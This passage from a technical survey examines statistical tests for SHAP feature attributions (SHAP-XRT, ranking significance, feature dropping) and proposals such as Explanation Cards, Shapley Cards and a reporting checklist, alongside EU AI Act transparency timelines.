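The tests described so far assess features across many cases. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) ask what a score for a single case can establish. In their example, a patient's age scores 0.30, blood pressure 0.15, weight 0.35 and height 0.20. Reporting only weight, the highest score, would leave out a lot, but reporting every positive score would tell the doctor little about how the model decided.

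They work with a model whose output is a probability between 0 and 1, and with the conditional value function. The feature's marginal contribution to each set C of other features gets its own test. The null hypothesis is that the model's output has the same distribution whether one knows only C or both C and the feature. The test works as follows:

1. Fix C and the feature at the patient's values, fill in the rest at random and record the output.
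2. Fix only C, fill in the rest at random and record the output, repeating this K times.
3. Add 1 to the number of outputs in step 2 that are at least as large as the one in step 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

Write γ for the average marginal contribution and α for the significance level. When K is large, the expected p-value is at most 1 − γ, and if γ is negative it is at least γ². This gives three ranges:

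| Marginal contribution | At α = 0.05 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| γ above 1 − α | above 0.95 | a claim that the feature raises the output, given C |
| γ below −√α | below about −0.22 | no such claim, because one should not expect to reject the null hypothesis |
| anything between | −0.22 to 0.95 | no conclusion either way |

The test detects only features that raise the output. A contribution of −0.96 fails the test but would pass if the analyst tested the probability of the opposite outcome.

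The full SHAP value has a similar bound. Its null hypothesis is that there is no set C for which the feature changes the distribution of the output. The expected p-value is at most 2 × (1 − SHAP value), so at the 5% level a score supports a claim of importance only if it is at least about 0.975. All four of the patient's scores are well below that.

Even a decisive feature can fail the test. When both fair coins in the AND model come up 1, changing a alone would change the output from 1 to 0. If b is known, a contributes 1/2. But the random outputs in step 2 are 1 half the time, so the p-value is about 0.5, which is no evidence that a matters. A contribution in the middle range therefore doesn't show that a feature is unimportant.

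These bounds apply when each step uses one random draw. Teneggi and colleagues also consider comparing averages over many draws. As the number of draws grows, any positive contribution, however small, eventually gets the lowest possible p-value. The analyst's choice of how many draws to average can therefore determine whether almost nothing passes the test or almost anything does. Teneggi and colleagues present their result as a way to understand Shapley values rather than as a new explanation method, which seems the right use for it.

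### Would the ranking survive more sampling?

Readers often care less about the exact scores than about which feature comes first. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests whether the sampled scores are accurate enough to support the order. For the top feature, the null hypothesis is that some other feature has a higher true score. The test accounts for the analyst having chosen this feature because it ranked first, since sampling error often inflates the highest score. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the procedure compares the second feature with all those below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails to reject. A second procedure tests whether a top group, such as the top five, contains the right features in any order.

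They ran this on neural networks for five datasets, explaining 30 cases from each. On German Credit, the procedure could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases at the 5% level. At best, it verified the first six places. An earlier method by Neuhof and Benjamini, which corrects for all pairwise comparisons, tended to verify fewer.

An analyst who fails to verify a ranking can take more samples, but stopping as soon as the result becomes significant would produce too many false positives. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that stays valid however often the analyst checks. StableSHAP discards the samples for two features it can't separate and draws a larger new set for both. For features i and j, the number each needs is about

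n = (1.96 / gap between the scores)² × (variance of i + variance of j)

where the variances are those of single sampled contributions. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.01 takes about 770 samples per feature and a gap of 0.001 takes about 77,000. Equal scores, such as those of the two coins in the AND model, have no order to find. SPRT-SHAP was so strict that it failed to verify the order of the top five within its budget in nearly every setting.

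These tests can show that a ranking is not yet worth reporting. But they apply to one trained model, so a verified ranking can still change after retraining. *shapley*, a package for the statistical language R, selects features across many trained models and is meant to keep users from having to choose an arbitrary number of top features.

### Is it safe to drop a feature that scores zero?

People often use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which columns to delete. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this can go wrong even when a feature's marginal SHAP value is zero for every real case. Their example has data points that lie on a ring, but a smaller one is easier to check. Let x1 be 0, 1 or 2 and x2 be 0 or 1, and suppose only three combinations occur, equally often:

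| x1 | x2 | Occurs in the data | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the combinations that occur, x1 determines the output, while x2 alone cannot tell us whether the output is 1 or −1. Yet x1 always scores zero and x2 gets all the credit. This happens because the marginal value function also uses outputs for combinations that never occur, which here makes the contributions of x1 cancel exactly. In the first row, learning x1 first lowers the expected output from 0 to −1, and learning it second raises the output from 0 to 1.

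The remedy is to shuffle each column separately before computing the scores. The shuffled data contain all six combinations, and the mean absolute score of x1 becomes 2/3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature has no effect anywhere in this larger set of combinations if and only if its score is zero throughout the set.

They also bound the error from ignoring a feature with a small score. Suppose the model has d features, its outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε. Then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar bound, with an added error term, holds for Kernel SHAP even if it estimates the true SHAP values poorly.

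This bound is informative only if d²ε is less than 0.25, because a function that always returned 1/2 would have a mean squared error of at most 0.25. With 10 features, ε must be below 0.0025, and with 100 features, below 0.000025. The error is also an average over shuffled data, which may contain many impossible cases.

Shuffling makes dropping features safer but doesn't produce a short list of features to keep. If a model averages two identical columns, only one is needed for real cases. In the shuffled data, the columns differ and both affect the output, so neither scores zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say better methods exist for eliminating features, and offer theirs to people who already use SHAP for this.

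### Four questions about one column

A paper may call its features "statistically significant" on the strength of any of these tests, but they answer four different questions. Suppose a loan model uses several features, including two identical income columns to which it gives equal weight. The answers for those columns differ:

| Question | Suitable methods | Answer for the two income columns |
|---|---|---|
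| Is the score above noise? | BorutaSHAP, PowerSHAP | Yes for both, if income matters enough to the model |
| Is the ranking stable? | SPRT-SHAP, StableSHAP | Not between these two, because their true scores are equal |
| Does the feature help prediction? | LLpowershap, shap-select | Together they do, but either could replace the other, and shap-select would keep one |
| Does it matter for this one case? | SHAP-XRT | It depends on what else is known, because the second column adds nothing to the first |

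MinShap, which takes a feature's smallest contribution, would answer the third question more strictly and drop both columns. The way CLE-SH selects features does not exactly match any of the four questions, because it tests whether neighbouring features have scores of different sizes across the cases.

The tests help least with the fourth question, which is the one a refused applicant would ask. If income contributed 0.30 to the predicted risk, the applicant could conclude nothing from SHAP-XRT's bounds. A comparison with noise would show that the model uses income in general, which the applicant probably assumed already.

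## Explanation cards, disclosure cards and reporting checklists

A statistical test can show that a SHAP value stands out from noise, but the reader still has to decide what to conclude from it. Three proposals from 2026 would shift some of that work to the people who produce the values. The most ambitious, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), calls for every explanation to come with a card that states which conclusions it supports.

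### Three conclusions from one score

Their example is a doctor who uses a model that predicts heart disease and wants to decide whether to trust its prediction. The patient is 43, and age has a SHAP value of −0.22. From this score and a dependence plot, the doctor might conclude that:

- patients who resemble this one have similar scores for age (stability)
- this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, because a 53-year-old in the plot has a score of zero (extrapolation)
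- predicted risk rises with age, because the scores in the plot do (monotonicity)

All three are claims about the model. A doctor who then concluded that age itself causes the disease would be making a further mistake that many published papers make.

Günther and colleagues tested these conclusions with models trained on a public dataset of heart patients. Stability held in a boosted-tree model with shallow trees, where most patients aged about 43 had scores between −0.3 and −0.1. It failed in a random forest with no limit on tree depth. Among one patient and the 50 most similar ones, some people of nearly the same age had positive scores and others had negative ones. A doctor can't tell from a single score which kind of model produced it.

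Extrapolation and monotonicity failed even in the boosted-tree model. For one patient and 50 neighbours, the scores for age rose with age. But when the researchers raised that patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. A dependence plot for age shows only age's score, but changing a patient's age can also change the scores of other features. One such feature may have been exercise-induced angina (chest pain), whose score varied from 0.3 to 0.5 among the neighbours who had it.

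A two-feature model is enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose half the patients are old, half have angina, and the two features are independent. The average prediction is 0.8.

| Patient | Predicted risk score | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no angina | 0 | −0.35 | −0.45 |
| Old, no angina | 1 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Young, angina | 1.2 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Old, angina | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

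Old patients have a higher score for age than young patients, whether or not they have angina. Yet if a young patient with angina became old, the prediction would fall from 1.2 to 1, because the score for age would rise by 0.10 while the score for angina fell by 0.30. In this model, the change in the score for age is halfway between the effect of age on the patient's own prediction, −0.2, and its average effect across all patients, 0.4. The score for age rises even for patients with angina because that average includes patients without angina, whose predictions increase with age.

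### Where a dependence plot can be trusted

Extrapolation and monotonicity are safe in an additive model, where each feature has its own curve. The SHAP value of age is the height of the age curve minus its average height. Changing a patient's age doesn't affect the SHAP values of other features, so the SHAP value of age changes by exactly as much as the prediction.

Few models are additive everywhere, but one may be close to additive for patients like the one in question. Günther and colleagues prove a bound on how close. Take a region U of similar patients and a model f with d features. For each feature, look at patients in U who have the same value of it and calculate the variance of its SHAP values among them, then average this variance over the patients in the region. In an additive model the result is zero. If it is at most ε for every feature, some additive model g satisfies

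average over U of (f(x) − g(x))² ≤ d²ε

We build g by starting from the average prediction and adding, for each feature, the average SHAP value among patients in U who share this patient's value of that feature.

In the two-feature model, the young patients' scores for age are −0.35 and −0.05, which have a variance of 0.0225. The variance is the same for old patients and for both values of angina, so d²ε is 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09. The additive model predicts 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 where the real outputs are 0, 1, 1.2 and 1. Each prediction is off by 0.3, so the mean squared error is also 0.09. Since the error equals the bound here, the bound can't be tightened in general.

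It can be loose, though. Taking square roots, the typical error is at most d times the typical spread in the scores. If ten features each had a spread of 0.05, the theorem would guarantee only that the typical error is no more than 0.5. That allows for the worst case, in which the features' deviations all line up. If they were uncorrelated, the error would be about 0.16. Günther and colleagues suggest fitting g and measuring its error, which is more useful than relying on the bound. (Bhattacharjee and colleagues' bound for dropping a feature has the same form, but their ε limits the size of a score and not its variation.)

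### What the Explanation Card contains

The card for a SHAP explanation applies this idea to one patient. The provider of the model produces it as follows:

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to this one, where the distance between two patients is their largest difference on any feature. The ranges of values among these neighbours define the region, and the card lists them.
2. For each feature, plot the neighbours' SHAP values against their values of that feature, and highlight the patient.
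3. Fit a curve to the points, as an estimate of how the feature affects the prediction.
4. Take each neighbour in turn, vary the feature across the region while holding the others fixed, and trace how the prediction changes. Shift each trace up or down so that it passes through that neighbour's own point.
5. Draw the highest and lowest of these traces as dotted lines.

The dotted lines form an envelope around the fitted curve. A doctor starts at a patient's point and reads the values of the two lines at another age. If the point is at −0.22 at age 43 and the lines are at −0.05 and 0.08 at age 53, the predicted score would rise by between 0.17 and 0.30. If the lines were instead at −0.60 and 0.50, the score could fall by as much as 0.38 or rise by as much as 0.72, and the doctor should conclude nothing about age from the plot.

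In an additive model all the traces coincide, so the envelope is a single line. In the two-feature model it is very wide. The fitted curve for age rises from −0.2 to 0.2, which suggests that growing old adds 0.4 to the predicted score. But at old age the envelope runs from −0.25 to 0.65. A young patient with angina starts at −0.05, so the envelope is consistent with any change from −0.20 to +0.70, and the true change is −0.20. Seeing this range on the card would have stopped the doctor from making the mistake.

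In the published example, the boosted-tree model classifies a man as sick, with a score of 0.565 on a scale where any positive score means sick. The envelope for age is narrow, so the doctor can treat the fitted curve as a rough guide to the model. Günther and colleagues also print a patient's card for the random forest, where the envelope is so wide that the card serves only as a warning. They present this as part of the card's purpose, and they are right that a warning is better than a misleading chart, but the people who most need help with a complex model may get none.

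The envelope is a good answer to the extrapolation and monotonicity mistakes, but it has limits. It comes from the patients in the sample, so another patient in the same region could fall outside it. The region in the example is broad, with ages from 29 to 62 and cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl, and many doctors would not call everyone in it similar. Günther and colleagues don't say how wide an envelope can be before it is too wide, so readers have to judge that. They suggest choosing a region where the model is nearly additive before studying the scores, which is reasonable for an honest provider but lets a less honest one shrink the region until the chart looks tidy. A careful reader could notice this because the card lists the region's limits.

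### How little one set of scores can reveal

The idea for the cards came from a theoretical result. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked what someone learns about a model from an explanation of one prediction. Suppose a doctor knows only that the model is some decision tree. The prediction for one patient rules out all the trees that would have given a different output, and the patient's SHAP values rule out more. The researchers call the explanation informative if the trees left after the doctor sees the SHAP values are less flexible as a group than those left after the prediction alone. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in a group can match labels of +1 and −1 assigned at random to randomly drawn cases.

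SHAP values are never informative in this sense if the tree can have any depth. A patient's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the patient. When features are continuous, other patients drawn at random will almost certainly share none. A deep enough tree can put each of them in its own tiny leaf, with any output, without changing the first patient's SHAP values. Those values are therefore compatible with any predictions for the other patients in the sample.

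More surprisingly, the result also holds for additive models whose curves are deep trees. SHAP recovers the height of each curve perfectly at the patient's own values, but if the curve for age can jump anywhere, knowing its height at 43 gives no information about its height at 44. SHAP values are informative for trees with a known depth limit if the sample of cases used to measure flexibility is large enough.

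SHAP values reveal at least one fact about even a complex model. By the sum rule, anyone who knows a prediction and its SHAP values can work out the model's average prediction. The definition does not count this fact, because a deep tree can match the labels and still have any average. The proof also assumes continuous features, but real patients often have the same sex or the same age in years. And someone who knows how a model was trained usually knows more about it than that it is a tree. The theorem is best read as a worst case. Without some assurance that the model is simple or stable, one patient's score cannot be used to predict how the model treats another patient.

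The 2026 paper adds such an assurance. The provider of a model with outputs between 0 and 1 specifies a region and guarantees that, throughout the region, each feature's SHAP value stays within a given tolerance of the patient's. Günther and colleagues prove that the explanation is then informative if the tolerances add up to less than the prediction or less than 1 minus the prediction. For example, if the prediction is 0.7 and the tolerances total 0.2, every prediction in the region lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

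This standard is easy to meet. Tolerances totalling 0.69 would also meet it, although they would allow predictions anywhere from 0.01 to 1. The proof uses only the limits on the predictions, not the SHAP values, so a provider who told the doctor that similar patients get predictions between 0.5 and 0.9 would meet the standard without computing any SHAP values. The theorem is therefore a better argument for describing how stable a model is than for explaining it with SHAP.

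### The Shapley Card

Pliatsika argues that changing SHAP's settings changes the question being answered. She proposes a Shapley Card with eight fields, on which the provider discloses the settings. The last column below fills in the card for the man in the heart disease example, using details from Günther and colleagues' paper.

| Field | What the provider discloses | Entry for the heart patient |
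|---|---|---|
| Intended context | the reason for the explanation | a doctor wants to decide whether to trust the prediction |
| Explicand | the case or cases to explain | one male patient |
| Model | the model and its inputs | 100 boosted trees of depth 3, trained on a public heart disease dataset |
| Target | the outcome to explain | the model's raw score, 0.565 |
| Reference | the background data | not specified |
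| Attributes | any grouping of features | none, each feature has its own score |
| Assumptions | how the software fills in unknown features | marginal value function |
| Other | approximations and their error | the fast method for trees, which does not sample sets of features |

The Explanation Card guards against three misreadings, but neither the card nor the paper's description of its methods identifies the background data (the gap in the fifth row). Without that information, readers can't tell what zero means. A score of −0.22 for age could mean that the patient is young compared with everyone in the dataset, or with some smaller group.

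The target is easy to confuse with the reference. Pliatsika explains the difference using the student who got a B+ and not an A−. If A− students are the reference, the software uses their marks to fill in unknown ones. Choosing "the grade is an A−" as the target defines success as getting that grade, so features matter only if they help or prevent it. Her two cards for the woman who was refused an audition differ in both target and reference.

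The context field is for the reason an explanation is wanted, but both of those cards have only "Local" there, meaning that they explain one case. The woman's agent wanted to know why she had not made the waiting list, and a reader would need to know that to judge whether the other settings suited the question. If the card's designer leaves the reason out, busy providers probably will too.

Pliatsika anticipates the objection that so many settings would overload the reader. She replies that explanation is complicated and that hiding the choices doesn't remove them. An auditor would probably agree, but an applicant is unlikely to learn much from being told that the lender used a marginal value function. Pliatsika calls the card a starting point and asks for versions that suit readers with different technical knowledge. She also wants guidelines that match common questions to settings. For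 instance, an audit for systematic bias might need the whole population as its reference, while advice to one person might need similar people. Without such guidelines, her card helps experts spot badly chosen settings but doesn't help beginners choose good ones.

### A ten-item checklist for published studies

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, wrote their checklist for the authors and reviewers of research papers. It covers SHAP and other methods that divide a prediction among features. The ten items fall into three groups:

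- The question: the model and the output to explain, the features and any grouping or rescaling, and the background data.
- The method: the value function, the way the software samples sets of features, the mathematical properties that the scores satisfy, and the approximation error with its random seeds.
- The evidence: a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known ways in which the method can fail in this setting.

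The sanity check is to randomise the model's parameters or the training labels and check whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, the explanation can't be describing what the model learned. Faithfulness is how well the scores match the model's behaviour, and stability is how much the scores change when the input changes slightly.

Sarpong and Commey show that such a report can fit in one paragraph by filling in the checklist for a credit model with 14 features, using the marginal value function and 1,000 reference cases. In the report, they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which makes their separate scores harder to interpret.

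The example also shows that a report can look complete and still mislead. Sarpong and Commey write that there is no sampling error because the algorithm for trees is exact. It is exact for the 1,000 reference cases, but if those are a sample from a larger training set, another sample would give somewhat different scores. The checklist also requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but the example reports only faithfulness. A measure of stability would help a reader judge whether similar applicants have similar scores.

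Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey list three ways that applied papers misread a score: as proof of a cause, as the effect of raising a feature by one unit, or as evidence about the phenomenon under study. A list like this could help ordinary readers more than several of the checklist's ten items, but the checklist has no item on the conclusions that a result supports. The closest is the item on known failures.

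They also give a procedure for comparing two explanations that disagree. An analyst should first check that both explain the same output with the same features, then compare their value functions and background data, then measure the approximation error in each. The analyst should report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference. This is a sound way to tell whether explanations differ because they measure different things or because of noise, and it requires the details that a Shapley Card would contain.

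### Settings or permitted conclusions

The three proposals overlap less than their names suggest:

| | Explanation Card | Shapley Card | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | the person using the prediction, such as a doctor | anyone who receives the explanation | researchers and reviewers |
| Background data and value function | absent from the published SHAP example | included | included |
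| Sampling error | absent from the published SHAP example | included | included, with random seeds |
| Checks on the explanation | spread of scores and width of the envelope | none | sanity check, faithfulness and stability |
| Conclusions the reader may draw | included, for each feature | not included | not included, apart from known failures |
| Extra work for the provider | new calculations for each prediction | writing down the settings | writing down the settings and running several tests |

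Only the Explanation Card directly addresses the complaint that there is no agreed way to read the scores. The other two make an explanation reproducible and let an expert work out what it means, which is useful because few of the health-record studies reported their settings. A hospital could sensibly keep a Shapley Card on file and give the doctor an Explanation Card that also names the comparison group.

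Explanation cards, disclosure cards and reporting checklists do not make an explanation shorter. The complete heart disease card has a separate plot for every feature, so a model with 100 features would need 100 plots, and the provider would again have to choose which ones to show.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. In the heart disease example, the doctor could be a deployer.

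The act's transparency duty towards deployers applies to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, such a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that, where applicable, describe the system's ability to give information relevant to explaining its output and include any information deployers need to interpret that output.

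This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, sets two new starting dates for the part of the act that contains Article 13, and they match the ones in Günther and colleagues' paper:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 13 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
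| Systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The examples come from the National Law Review, which gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for stand-alone systems. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

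The argument for cards is plausible. In 2025, Günther and colleagues found it hard to imagine that explanations like SHAP, in their current form, would be appropriate under the act. A provider who supplies SHAP values with a medical system arguably has to help doctors interpret them, and a card does that better than a bare chart. But Article 13 concerns the instructions for a whole system, while a card explains a single prediction, so the instructions would have to teach doctors how to read the cards. Article 13 also doesn't name an explanation method, so a provider could leave out SHAP.

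More detailed official guidance may come from European technical standards and from Commission guidelines. European standards bodies are writing the standards for high-risk systems, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the act. The 2026 regulation cites delays in preparing these standards as one reason for the extra burden on companies. The regulation also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13. If the standards or the guidelines covered feature scores, they could settle some of the choices that the cards only disclose. American lenders already have official advice on selecting reasons for a refusal, but as the debt example showed, that advice does not cover how to group or read SHAP values.

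The act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right is in a different chapter from the transparency duty, and the new dates for Article 13 do not cover that chapter. It is less clear how the right works before the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect. Günther and colleagues suggest that a deployer could draw on the provider's card for such an explanation.

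### Would the cards help the people who read them?

Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, including studies of which conclusions people actually draw from an explanation and whether a card reduces their mistakes. The doctor is hypothetical, and the three misreadings are plausible but are the researchers' own suggestions. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe their checklist as a proposal, not a standard the research community has agreed on.

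Doctors may not find the SHAP card easy to read. Nearly half the clinicians in Haas and colleagues' interviews were at some point unsure what the values in a simple bar chart meant, and the card shows a scatter plot with a fitted curve and two dotted lines. Günther and colleagues acknowledge the card is technical and hope others will design simpler ones.

Their card for a different kind of explanation, written for a refused loan applicant, is much easier to read. The advice is to open a savings account and put at least 100 German marks in it. According to the card, this holds as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the result. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues as evidence that people understand such advice more easily when it covers a range of values instead of a single value. But the loan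 card starts from a change that would reverse the decision, which SHAP values don't identify, so the finding may not apply to them.

To test the SHAP card fairly, researchers would give some doctors an ordinary dependence plot and others the card, then ask both groups what the model would predict if the same patient were ten years older. Some of the cards should have wide envelopes, for which the right answer is "I can't tell from the plot."
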